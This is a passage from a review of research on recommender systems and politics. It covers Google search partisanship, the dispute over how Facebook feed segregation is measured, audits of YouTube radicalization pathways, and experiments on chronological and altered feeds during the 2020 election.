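Google Search has no friends list, so the algorithm's role is easier to isolate there. Robertson and colleagues (2023) surveyed Americans about their politics during the 2018 and 2020 elections and recorded the results Google showed them and the ones they followed. The researchers analysed 102,114 results for 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 results for 418 people in 2020, according to Northeastern University, where several of them worked.

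People's politics had a "small and inconsistent relationship" with how many partisan and unreliable news sources Google showed them, but a more consistent relationship with the results they chose to follow. Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans asymmetrically select into echo chambers when searching Google, researchers conclude* reports that strong partisans on both sides engaged with substantially more partisan and unreliable news than Google had shown them. They could do so by picking the more partisan results, going straight to their favourite sites, or following links from other platforms. Strong Republicans engaged with more unreliable news than strong Democrats did.

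This is fairly strong evidence against the conclusion Pariser drew from the "Egypt" searches, but it doesn't carry over to feeds. A person who types a query tells the search engine what she wants, so a model of her preferences has less effect on the results than it does in a feed, which has to predict what she wants without a query.

### A dispute about counting

The largest study of the Facebook feed came from a collaboration between Meta and academic researchers around the 2020 election. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) used aggregated data on 208 million American users to compare the political news they could have seen with what they saw and what they engaged with. It reported that ideological segregation was high and rose at each step, which would mean that the ranking added to it. It also found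 that a substantial part of the news ecosystem reached conservatives but hardly any liberals.

Their measure follows an index that the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro devised. For each source $j$, let $C_j$ and $L_j$ be the numbers of conservative and liberal views, let $C$ and $L$ be the totals, and let $s_j = C_j/(C_j + L_j)$ be the conservative share of its audience. Then

$$S = \sum_j \frac{C_j}{C}\, s_j - \sum_j \frac{L_j}{L}\, s_j.$$

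The index is 0 if both sides view the same sources in the same proportions, and 1 if they never view the same source.

How politically segregated audiences appear depends on whether a "source" means a whole website or a single page. Suppose YouTube hosts two political videos. Ninety conservatives and ten liberals watch one, and ten conservatives and ninety liberals watch the other. The segregation index is the average conservative share of the audience for what conservatives watch, minus the same average for what liberals watch. Counted by video, the index is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. Counted by website, YouTube has 100 viewers from each side, so the index is 0.

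Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the 2015 paper and left Facebook in 2020, based his objection on this problem. In a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), he pointed out that González-Bailón and colleagues found the rise after ranking when they counted by website, but no meaningful difference overall when they counted by page. In a longer analysis, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), he offered the possible explanation that the ranking may simply favour links to ordinary news sites over links to mixed sites such as YouTube and Reddit.

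To see how that would work, suppose the example also includes two partisan news sites whose audiences split 90 to 10 in opposite directions, and each side does half its viewing there and half on YouTube. Counted by website, the index is 0.32. If the ranking then hides every YouTube link, the index doubles to 0.64. Counted by page, the index is 0.64 both before and after, so the increase comes entirely from counting by website.

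González-Bailón and Lazer replied, in the same issue, that the page-level data do show more segregation after ranking for posts shared by friends and by Pages (the public profiles of organizations and celebrities). In groups, ranking greatly reduced segregation, and the two effects roughly cancel in the average. They added that the uniform "bubble" on the right grew after ranking, however they counted.

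Messing's argument about the average is stronger, especially since González-Bailón and colleagues warned that counting by website understates segregation. His reply also shows that a single number can't describe what the ranking does. He found a more complicated pattern than a simple bubble, in which the ranking showed both liberals and conservatives more liberal news than their contacts shared. He suspects the cause is that Facebook demotes posts that break or nearly break its rules, and that more of those posts come from conservatives. If he is right, the ranking showed conservatives more opposing news and liberals less.

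### Like-minded feeds without a biased algorithm

During the summer of 2020, the median American on Facebook got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side, according to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), another study from the collaboration with Meta. These figures alone don't show how much personalization narrowed what people saw.

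People tend to befriend people like themselves, which sociologists call homophily, and to follow Pages and join groups that suit them. If half of the posts available to someone come from her own side and 15% from the other, a random or chronological feed would show her those same proportions. The algorithm's contribution is the difference between the available posts and the displayed ones, so measuring it requires data on both.

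The label "like-minded" is also loose, because Nyhan and colleagues used a Facebook classifier to estimate the politics of each source rather than each post. A cousin's wedding photos therefore count as like-minded for a conservative user if the cousin is conservative. Political posts made up 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news made up 6.7%. Only about one in five users got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources.

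People can also narrow a feed themselves when they have the controls. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from late 2021 in which 102 Americans used a test news recommender. Half could only vote articles up or down. The other half could also see the political leanings the system had inferred for them on each topic and change them with sliders.

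Both groups steered the system toward less politically diverse news. With sliders, people who started with very partisan articles were more likely to move toward the centre, and people who started near the centre were somewhat more likely to move away from it. Liu and colleagues suggest that users look for a "sweet spot" of partisanship. This is tentative, because with 51 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation. People with sliders also became more aware of how little variety they were getting, which partly addresses Pariser's complaint that the filtering is invisible.

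### Showing people less of their own side

Nyhan and colleagues tested whether like-minded content hardens views in an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users who had agreed to take part. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook ranked everything from like-minded friends, Pages and groups lower in half of these users' feeds. The researchers chose the strongest reduction that would not leave some feeds nearly empty.

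| Share of what participants saw | Ordinary feed | Reduced feed |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources that were neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The share of content from like-minded sources fell by about a third, and more of its replacement came from politically neutral sources than from opposing ones. People with the altered feeds also saw slightly less uncivil content (2.81% of views instead of 3.15%) and less from accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation. They didn't spend significantly less time on Facebook. But when they came across a like-minded post, they were more likely to engage with it than people with ordinary feeds.

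Participants answered surveys in November and December, while their feeds still differed. The researchers had named eight main outcomes in advance, including affective polarization (dislike of the opposing party's supporters), ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election, and none changed measurably. Seven estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the researchers could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any of the eight outcomes. The eighth estimate, for how well people's votes and opinions of candidates fitted their ideology, was 0.056 SD toward more consistency, the opposite of what the bubble thesis predicts. The researchers also estimated 272 effects for subgroups, such as strong ideologues and people with especially one-sided feeds, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests.

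These null results are informative because the study was large enough to detect small effects. Meta's involvement is less worrying than it might seem because the academics took no money from the company, registered their analysis in advance and had the final say over the text, and Meta had agreed that it could not block publication.

The experiment may have changed little in people's political lives. The average participant with a reduced feed saw 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143. If about 7% of the missing 51 posts were political, as in the median user's feed, the treatment removed three or four like-minded political posts a day, during a presidential campaign that people were also following on television and hearing about from friends. That makes the null result much less surprising. It is evidence that this remedy doesn't work, and weaker evidence that years of like-minded posts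 had no effect. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the effects of earlier use, though the treatment's effects didn't differ by how long people had been on Facebook.

The researchers reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, for ethical reasons. Reducing it for people who already see a lot of it might have little effect, even if adding more would polarize them.

### Showing people more of their own side

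In *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*, Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025) built working news recommenders that picked items by each user's political orientation and interest in politics, and tested them on 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. In both countries, a recommender biased toward users' own politics made moderates more ideologically polarized but did not increase affective polarization, meaning dislike of the other side.

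Ludwig and colleagues also tested a politically balanced recommender. It reduced affective polarization among German moderates, compared with a random selection of news, but increased it among Germans with extreme views. Balancing a feed can therefore increase polarization among the people whom reformers most want to calm down.

Effects that appear only in one subgroup are easier to find by chance than effects on everyone, but chance is a less convincing explanation here because moderates in two countries showed the same result. Messing's longer analysis adds some support. It describes his own field experiment, in which giving political news more prominence in people's Facebook feeds shifted their positions toward the side that dominated the news they saw, particularly among moderates. Moderates may shift more because their views are less settled.

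The German and American experiments used recommenders that the researchers had deliberately biased, so they can't show how biased real recommenders are. The results fit with those of Nyhan and colleagues if one-sided news can make moderates more extreme but most people saw too little political news on Facebook in 2020 for a change in the feed to matter.

The tone of the news may matter as well as its political side. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) summarizes an earlier experiment by Ludwig and colleagues, which found that prolonged use of a recommender that favoured negative stories increased affective polarization. A recommender that balanced positive and negative stories brought people's ideological positions closer together.

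### Showing people their opponents at their worst

A recommender system that counts replies as well as clicks can show people posts they can't stand, because they stop to argue. Twitter's 2023 formula gave replies so much weight that an insult from an opposing politician could easily outrank a post the user was more likely to like. Pariser assumed that a system trained on clicks would hide opposing views, which follows if people engage only with what they like.

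The evidence from Twitter and X points more to exposure to political opponents than to a filter bubble. Twitter's engagement ranking showed participants in Milli's study more posts by political opponents than they wanted, and Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies help explain why X's ranking clashes with people's values.

The opposing posts that draw the most replies probably don't make the best case for the other side, and Milli's participants felt worse about their opponents after seeing the engagement feed. A measure that counts only cross-cutting posts would still rate such a feed well, because exposure to opponents was supposed to fix filter bubbles.

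Ranking may also reduce how much people see from moderate or mixed sources. In an experiment that moved Facebook users to a chronological feed, the ordinary ranking had shown them fewer posts from these sources and more from both like-minded and opposing ones, according to Messing. González-Bailón and Lazer agree that ranking increased like-minded posts but say it reduced opposing ones.

### The case for the bubble thesis today

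Defenders of the thesis can accept most of these findings, partly because averages can hide a large minority. If 20.6% of Facebook's 231 million monthly American users got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, that was about 48 million people. Nyhan and colleagues note that this group is large in absolute terms and that nobody fully understands why its members see so much like-minded content.

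Bakshy and colleagues counted friends as the user's choice, but Facebook also suggests friends, Pages and groups. Messing, who defends the ranking, concedes that none of the 2020 studies measured the effects of those suggestions. If they favour people who resemble a user's existing friends, Facebook's software caused some of the 21-point drop attributed to liberals' friends. The ranking also learns from clicks, so a small preference for one's own side can grow over time. A study of one election season would miss most of that growth.

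Facebook's control of the data is also a problem. Pariser pointed out in 2015 that nobody could reproduce Facebook's study without its permission, and that the company decided which studies to release. Facebook could not choose which papers from the 2020 collaboration to release, but outsiders still can't run such an experiment by themselves.

Pariser also worried that algorithms push aside important public news, a concern that has received much less attention than partisan bubbles. In his reply to Bakshy and colleagues, he supported it by saying that only 7% of what people click on Facebook is hard news. He misread the figure, which is the share of the hard news in their feeds that people clicked on. The 2020 figures are better support, since news made up less than 7% of the median feed, but they don't show that the ranking caused this, because friends mostly post about other things.

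The best reason to keep the question open is that the feeds have changed. The Facebook studies describe a service that mostly showed people posts from friends, Pages and groups they had chosen, so friends could matter much more than ranking. González-Bailón and Lazer noted in 2023 that Facebook had since added posts that the algorithm picks by itself. The more posts the system picks, the less a user's friends can account for the narrowing, and a lean in the ranking that made a difference of a point or two in 2015 could now make a much larger one.

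## Radicalization: whether recommendations lead people to extreme material

On YouTube, the recommender system picks most of the videos people are offered, and friends have little influence on what they see. YouTube has also drawn the most serious accusation against recommender systems, that they radicalize people. In a 2018 *New York Times* essay, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube recommended white supremacist rants after she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies, left-wing conspiracy theories after videos of Hillary Clinton, and videos about ultramarathons after videos about jogging. She thought YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

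A radicalization pathway, or rabbit hole, is a sequence of recommendations that leads someone step by step to more extreme material. It can radicalize a person only if YouTube recommends videos more extreme than the ones they already watch, they follow those recommendations, and watching the videos changes what they believe. A filter bubble only requires YouTube to recommend more of what they already watch.

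### What YouTube recommends

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues sorted 349 channels into mainstream media and three communities: the Intellectual Dark Web, a loose set of academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects; the alt-lite, which favours civic over racial nationalism; and the alt-right, which embraces white supremacy. The researchers collected more than 2 million recommendations between May and July 2019. These led easily from the Intellectual Dark Web to the alt-lite, but only recommendations of channels, not of individual videos, led to alt-right videos. People who had commented on the milder channels were more likely to comment on alt-right channels later.

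Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, came to the opposite conclusion a few months later. They classified 816 political channels, recorded which videos YouTube recommended alongside theirs, and found that the recommendations favoured mainstream media and cable news over independent channels. They also doubted the evidence from comments, because few views lead to a comment and some people comment only to provoke. The most popular video of Jordan Peterson, a central figure in the Intellectual Dark Web, had 4.7 million views but only about ten thousand comments.

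The two findings are more compatible than they look because the two teams were partly describing different parts of the page. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), a later audit of election misinformation, points out that YouTube's channel recommendations led to extreme channels while its video recommendations led to mainstream news.

But neither team gave its automated accounts a viewing history. Ledwich and Zaitsev thought this made little difference, because it would be odd for YouTube to use very different criteria for people who are logged in. McCann, in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, replied that their result therefore covers only newcomers to the platform. The objection is strong because the rabbit-hole claim is about what happens after the system has learned someone's tastes.

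Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, dealt with this by training 100,000 sock puppets. Each one watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, for 30 seconds each. The researchers then recorded its homepage and had it follow the "up next" recommendation for 20 steps. To score a video's slant, they looked at which well-known partisans the people who tweeted it followed:

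$$\text{slant} = \frac{R - L}{R + L},$$

where $R$ and $L$ count the follows of very right-wing and very left-wing figures. If those people made 30 follows on the right and 10 on the left, the video scores 0.5.

| | Very left accounts | Very right accounts |
|---|---|---|
| First homepage video is from the account's own category | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| First eight homepage videos, share from own category | 33.6% | 48.0% |
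| Average slant of like-minded videos, start of trail | −0.75 | +0.77 |
| Average slant of like-minded videos, after 20 steps | −0.79 | +0.79 |

The homepage clearly shows partisans more videos from their own side. But the videos got only slightly more extreme along the trail of recommendations, a change Haroon and colleagues call substantively small. The partisan accounts also had little room to become more extreme because the scale stops at 1, so the three moderate groups are a better test of the rabbit-hole effect. Their recommendations did not become detectably more extreme.

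The results were more worrying for recommendations from 4,150 channels that earlier audits had listed as politically problematic. Their share of all recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and then fell. About 36% of the accounts received at least one of these recommendations. The five groups together received about 90,000, so accounts that received any got two or three on average.

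But "problematic" is a broad category here. It includes QAnon and white identitarian channels, but also socialists and religious conservatives, and Ledwich and Zaitsev's examples of the latter are Ben Shapiro and PragerU. Someone who objects to white supremacist recommendations may not object to those. The accounts also always clicked the next video, which few people do.

Audits disagree on which way YouTube's recommendations lean politically. Haroon and colleagues found a bias to the right. For their centrist accounts, 44% of the first homepage videos came from the right or the very right, and 30% from the centre. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, concluded the reverse from six types of simulated user. In a New York University study, real people logged in to their own accounts and clicked through more than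 20 recommendations, following fixed rules. Their recommendations leaned slightly to the right of centre whatever their politics. Megan Brown, one of the researchers, told Angwin in The Markup that they counted something as a rabbit hole only if it passed a threshold near the extremes of the ideological distribution. By that standard, rabbit holes were less common than people had feared.

The *Systematic review* of YouTube recommendations and problematic content is more alarming. It found that six of seven studies implicated the recommender in pathways to extremist content, and one of them found extremist videos within two clicks of videos made to counter extremism. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* compared YouTube with Reddit and Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and found that only YouTube promoted extreme content. But a pathway can exist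 without many people taking it. An earlier version of Haroon's audit, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), cites two studies in which about 5% and 16% of pathways led from moderate to extreme channels, and most of the 16% led to channels on the left.

YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and claimed that this cut watch time of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70%. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues report this claim in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), but note that testing the change would require recreating the old YouTube, which is impossible as far as they know. The improvement may also have been uneven, since one group repeated an earlier audit and found that recommendations on subjects such as 9/11 conspiracies had become worse.

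### What people watch

People may ignore extreme recommendations, or they may find extreme videos without YouTube's help. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, using the browsing records of 309,813 Americans on a desktop panel run by Nielsen, a market-research company. The records run from January 2016 to December 2019 and include 21 million video views. They show which page each person visited just before a video.

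| Page before the video | Far-right videos | Left-leaning videos | Centrist videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 35.8% | 40.1% | 32.0% |
| YouTube homepage | 7.9% | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| Search | 6.4% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| A channel's page | 6.9% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| An outside website | 41.3% | 33.7% | 40.2% |
| Other | 1.9% | 2.3% | 3.1% |

The researchers treat only views that follow another video as possible recommendations. But the homepage is also personalized, and if views from it are counted, recommendations could account for about 44% of far-right views and 51% of left-leaning ones. The true shares may be higher, because a video opened from a background tab can look as if it came from an outside site.

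The researchers found that far-right videos did not become more common as a session went on. An increase would be expected if the system led people toward the far right. In long sessions, far-right videos were slightly more common near the start. Four in five sessions consisted of a single video, which leaves little time for a gradual move toward extreme material.

Far-right viewers on YouTube were three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right sites elsewhere. This suggests that they already had the interest before they watched, although they could also have developed it on YouTube and then gone to those sites.

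Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested whether "anti-woke" channels, which oppose progressive movements on race and identity, act as a gateway to the far right. In an average month, 2% of people who mostly watched anti-woke channels moved to the far right, and 6% of far-right viewers moved the other way. Moving to the far right was therefore unusual for any one viewer. But the anti-woke audience grew much larger than the far-right one, and once it was more than three times as large, more people would have been moving to the far right than leaving it for anti-woke channels.

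These records don't include the recommendations that people saw and ignored. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension to record those too, in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022). According to Thought Shrapnel's *An end to rabbit hole radicalization?* (2023), they followed 1,181 people, and only 6% watched videos from extremist channels. Most of these viewers had subscribed to such channels, and many arrived through links on other sites. They tended to score high on racial resentment or hostile sexism. The researchers set rules for what counted as a rabbit hole so they could measure how often one occurred, and concluded that resentful people were seeking out the videos.

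Subscribing to a channel is good evidence that someone wants more of it, but it doesn't show how they found it. A recommendation could have introduced them to the channel years earlier. The data come from 2020, after YouTube's changes, so they can't show whether this happened. Chen and colleagues also found that resentful people who watch a lot of this material get recommended more of it. In their data, then, the recommender mostly suggested extreme videos to people who already wanted them, though it could still have deepened their interest.

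### Separating the viewer from the recommender

Viewing records mix what a person wants with what YouTube offers. The "counterfactual bots" that Hosseinmardi and colleagues built in 2023 were an attempt to pull the two apart:

1. The researchers took a real person's sequence of 120 videos from a later Nielsen panel, covering October 2021 to December 2022.
2. Four bots, each logged in to its own Google account, watched the first 60 videos. YouTube then had the same history for all four.
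3. One bot, the control, watched the person's actual next 60 videos. The others took what YouTube offered: the top video in the sidebar, a random one of the sidebar's first 30, or a random one of the homepage's first 15.
4. The researchers scored how partisan each bot's last 60 videos were, and compared them.

They define the person's preference as the difference

$$\hat{y}^{\text{pref}} = y^{\text{control}} - y^{\text{rule}}.$$

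Suppose the person's own videos average 0.20 toward the right and those of the bot that takes the top recommendation average 0.08. The preference is the difference, 0.12, so she chose more partisan videos than the system would have given her. A negative number would mean that the system would have given her more partisan videos than she chose.

The researchers ran this for 125 histories, 32 centrist and 93 with heavy far-right viewing, deliberately including far more heavy viewers than a random sample would. For centrists, all four bots saw mostly non-partisan videos and differed little. For far-right viewers, every kind of recommendation was more moderate than what they watched themselves, and the gap widened with the amount of far-right content in their history. The baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08.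 The gap didn't change meaningfully as the bots followed more recommendations, so the recommendations didn't become more extreme.

The method also helped explain why people in the earlier panel who watched several far-right videos in a row tended to watch more of them later. The burst seems to be a sign that the person's interest had grown, rather than a trigger that made the recommender overreact. Bots with the same burst in their history got videos that were more moderate than the ones the real people went on to watch.

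The researchers then tested how long a far-right viewing history affects YouTube's recommendations. Bots copied a far-right viewer for 30 or 120 videos and then switched to a centrist's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 centrist ones, regardless of the length of the earlier history. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30, but a small share of far-right videos was still there after 90, and they faded more slowly for bots with the longer history. Someone who loses interest in extreme videos can therefore clear most of them from her recommendations fairly quickly by watching something else, but not if she keeps clicking on the ones that remain.

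This is the best evidence that YouTube doesn't push the average viewer to extremes, but "preference" is a little too strong a word. The control bot replays what a real person chose while YouTube was making recommendations to her. If the system had given her a taste for far-right videos in 2018, the method would count that taste as her own in 2022. The bots also pick by simple rules, whereas a person who always chose the most partisan of 30 sidebar videos could end up watching extreme videos found entirely through recommendations.

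The panel also leaves out phones, and the bots squeezed several months of viewing into two or three days by watching for half as long as the real people had.

### Whether extreme videos change beliefs

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people, because an audit can't measure people's beliefs.

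In three of them, participants answered a survey about gun control or the minimum wage and came back a week later to watch videos. Each session started with a liberal or conservative "seed" video on that subject. Liberals and conservatives always got a seed from their own side, while moderates got either one at random. Participants then chose their next video from four recommendations, and did this four times. The researchers had collected the recommendations from YouTube itself. Half the participants got "slanted" recommendations, where three of the four agreed with the last video and one disagreed. The rest got "balanced" recommendations, where two agreed and two disagreed. People had to watch at least 30 seconds of each video, and the average session lasted about 23 minutes.

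The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with people given balanced recommendations, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Attitudes mostly didn't change. On a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), ten of the twelve comparisons between slanted and balanced recommendations found no significant effect. The two exceptions came from the same minimum-wage experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 further right and moderates who began with a conservative video moved 0.05. An almost identical experiment with a different sample found neither effect. The studies could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. A shift of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question.

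Under slanted recommendations, moderates who started with a conservative seed video did end up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. So the videos could persuade people, and the survey could detect the change.

That makes the null result more credible, but the treatment was mild. Changing one recommendation in four shifted viewing by 6 to 12 percentage points over about four choices, or a quarter to a half of one video. A shift that small is unlikely to have changed many people's views on guns.

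The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment. Its 1,032 participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage without choosing any, much as in YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts. The videos either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalating sequences had no detectable effect on attitudes compared with the constant ones. Almost 90% of participants said they had learned something, and the escalation didn't affect that either.

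Liu and colleagues answer the complaint that 23 minutes is too short by pointing out that the median persuasion experiment in the journal PNAS over the previous decade exposed people for 101 seconds, and that many of these experiments found effects. This is a fair defense of short experiments, but it doesn't address slow change. A person who watches similar videos every evening for two years may end up with different friends and different sources of news. The researchers accept that they can't rule out effects of months or years of exposure, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. They also avoided white nationalism and vaccine scepticism for ethical reasons, so they tested ordinary policy disputes on which most adults have already heard the arguments.

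Liu and colleagues describe a longer experiment with a similar result, in which Haroon and others followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users after nudging them toward balanced news. The nudges led people to watch more of it and reduced the ideological imbalance in their viewing, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Like the Facebook experiment that showed people fewer like-minded posts, this one tested a remedy for one-sided viewing, not the harm such viewing may do.

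In non-experimental studies, exposure to radical content is correlated with radical beliefs. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, a systematic review, pooled seven studies of people who came across radical content online and found a correlation of 0.28 with radical attitudes or behaviour, compared with 0.04 for news media. The 0.28 correlation accounts for about 8% of the differences between people, and Chen's results suggest that part of it arises because people's existing beliefs lead them to view such content.

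### TikTok and short video

TikTok gives its users less choice than YouTube's main site because the next video plays without the user selecting it. If recommendations lead people to extreme material, the effect should be easier to find on TikTok, but the audits so far are small or hard to compare.

*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 automated accounts posing as people aged 22 to 25. Each account watched partisan videos, and the researchers then collected its first ten recommendations without playing them. Watching alone did not produce meaningful political personalization, which is evidence against the idea that lingering on a few political clips will fill the feed with them. But real users also like, follow, comment and search, so the accounts may have given TikTok too little to learn from. TikTok also typically keeps only 30 to 50% of its feed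 for known interests and fills the rest with new material, according to earlier work cited in the audit.

Other results are less reassuring. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites work reporting that TikTok's recommendations skewed toward Republican content during the 2024 presidential race, and that the platform rewarded divisive messages in the 2025 German election. A partisan skew is different from a path to extremism, because it can be the same for everyone and need not increase as a person watches. The audit also cites a paper on the poor reproducibility and short-term validity of TikTok audits, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single audit. For X, the strongest recent evidence comes from an experiment on real users' feeds, but it measured political attitudes rather than whether recommendations led users to extreme material.

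### Rare users, removed videos and the older YouTube

A defender of the rabbit-hole claim can point out that averages can hide rare cases, as they can with harm to wellbeing. YouTube has more than 250 million active users in the United States. If its recommendations radicalized one in 10,000 of them, that would be more than 25,000 people, but a sample the size of Liu's would include only about one of them.

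The bot study partly addresses this argument, because it oversampled the heaviest far-right viewers and found that the recommender had the strongest moderating effect for them. But those viewers were already extreme. The people who matter most for the claim are moderates who are becoming extreme, and nobody can identify them in advance. The argument also differs from Tufekci's worry, which was radicalization on a mass scale, and the evidence against that is fairly good.

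Studies that include only videos still available will undercount extreme ones if those are the most likely to disappear. When Hosseinmardi and colleagues looked up the videos in their 2016–2019 panel, about 20% were no longer available, including all those from the conspiracy channel Infowars, which YouTube had terminated. The researchers found the original channels of 69,611 missing videos in older datasets and used these to train a classifier that guessed the politics of the other missing videos from what people watched around the same time. It separated far-right videos from the rest well, with a score of 0.97 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They kept only confident guesses, so their figures for far-right viewing are a lower bound, and they repeated some of the tests with a looser threshold. This seems a reasonable fix, but it is less convincing for studying how people reached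 the missing videos, because the classifier used the surrounding viewing to label them.

The hardest objection to answer is that YouTube has changed since the years people complained about, and most of the careful audits cover only 2019 onward. The panel data go back to 2016, when YouTube still used the system that Tufekci criticized. The share of people who mostly watched far-right news was about 0.05% and declined slightly after a peak at the end of 2016, while far-right videos' share of watch time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%. These figures fit better with a small audience watching more than with mass conversion, and a recommender could have encouraged the extra viewing. The panel can't show whether it did, because it recorded what those viewers watched but not what YouTube recommended to them.

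Recommendations may also influence which videos people make. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) argues that extremism on YouTube comes partly from the platform's incentives, which influence what creators produce, as well as from its algorithm. YouTube pays creators for views, so if its system rewards provocative videos, people will make more of them. Viewers will then find these videos through subscriptions and outside links as well as recommendations. The studies that used bots and a copy of YouTube took the existing videos as given, so they could not have detected this effect.

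## Whether feed ranking changes political attitudes

A feed can change someone's politics without making her an extremist, and researchers can test for this more directly than for radicalization by randomizing how the feed is ranked. Three such experiments on people's own feeds seem to conflict. One took Facebook and Instagram users off the algorithm in 2020 and found no change in attitudes. Another showed X users less or more partisan hostility in 2024, which shifted their feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The third switched X's algorithm on or off in 2023. Switching it on moved users' policy views to the right, but switching it off did not change them.

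### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, ran the largest of the three experiments, as part of the collaboration between Meta and academic researchers. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reports a sample of about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, some got a chronological feed and the rest kept the usual ranking. The researchers invited everyone to five surveys and tracked some of what they did elsewhere online, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

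The chronological feed greatly changed what people saw and did. They spent much less time on both platforms, and some moved to other platforms. On Facebook they saw about 15% more political content and about 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, but they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

The researchers detected no change in participants' affective polarization, issue polarization (how far apart people's policy positions are), political knowledge or several other attitudes. Cunningham (2023) compared this with two other Facebook experiments from the collaboration, one that removed reshared posts and the one in which Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content. All three had effects on affective polarization of less than 0.03 SD. He also notes that the surveys took place during the experiments, after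 about six weeks on average, so the attitude measures reflect only about half of the three months.

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quoted Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project independently, as writing that the changes "did not reduce polarization or improve political knowledge". The experiment tested whether a chronological feed repairs attitudes, but it did not test whether the algorithm had damaged them. Someone who learned to dislike Republicans from her feed in 2016 might still dislike them after six weeks of a different feed in 2020.

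Most reformers also wouldn't build a chronological feed. An expert in Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argued that the many posts on Facebook from pages, groups and friends only make sense with some ranking. An algorithm might do harm and still look no worse than a chronological feed.

### Meta's emergency measures

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Meta had changed the ranking while the experiment was running. Around the election, the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues did not report the measures. Bagchi and colleagues used another Meta dataset to count views of more than a thousand news sources. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election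 and stayed lower until early March 2021.

The public knows little about what the measures did. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. Facebook demoted posts in proportion to its software's confidence that they contained hate speech or incitement. It also demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud and publishers with low news-quality scores. It dropped many of these measures at the end of November or in December, and brought them back after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January.

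We can estimate how much this matters for exposure. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological share is 100, the algorithmic share was about 59. Suppose that the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment. Without them, the algorithmic share would have been

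$$\frac{59.1}{1 - 0.24} \approx 78,$$

which is still 22% lower than the chronological share. On these assumptions the measures explain nearly half of the gap, but they would have had to cut untrustworthy content by 41% to explain all of it. The calculation is rough, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and Bagchi and colleagues think that a surge in false election claims may have hidden part of the drop.

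The objection affects the attitude results differently. If Facebook's normal ranking makes people more hostile and its emergency ranking doesn't, an experiment comparing the emergency ranking with a chronological feed will miss the harm. But the average survey came six weeks after the start, in early November, so much of what people had seen by then came before the drop that Bagchi and colleagues date to election day. Meta may have introduced some measures earlier, though, and only the company and a congressional committee have the full list with dates.

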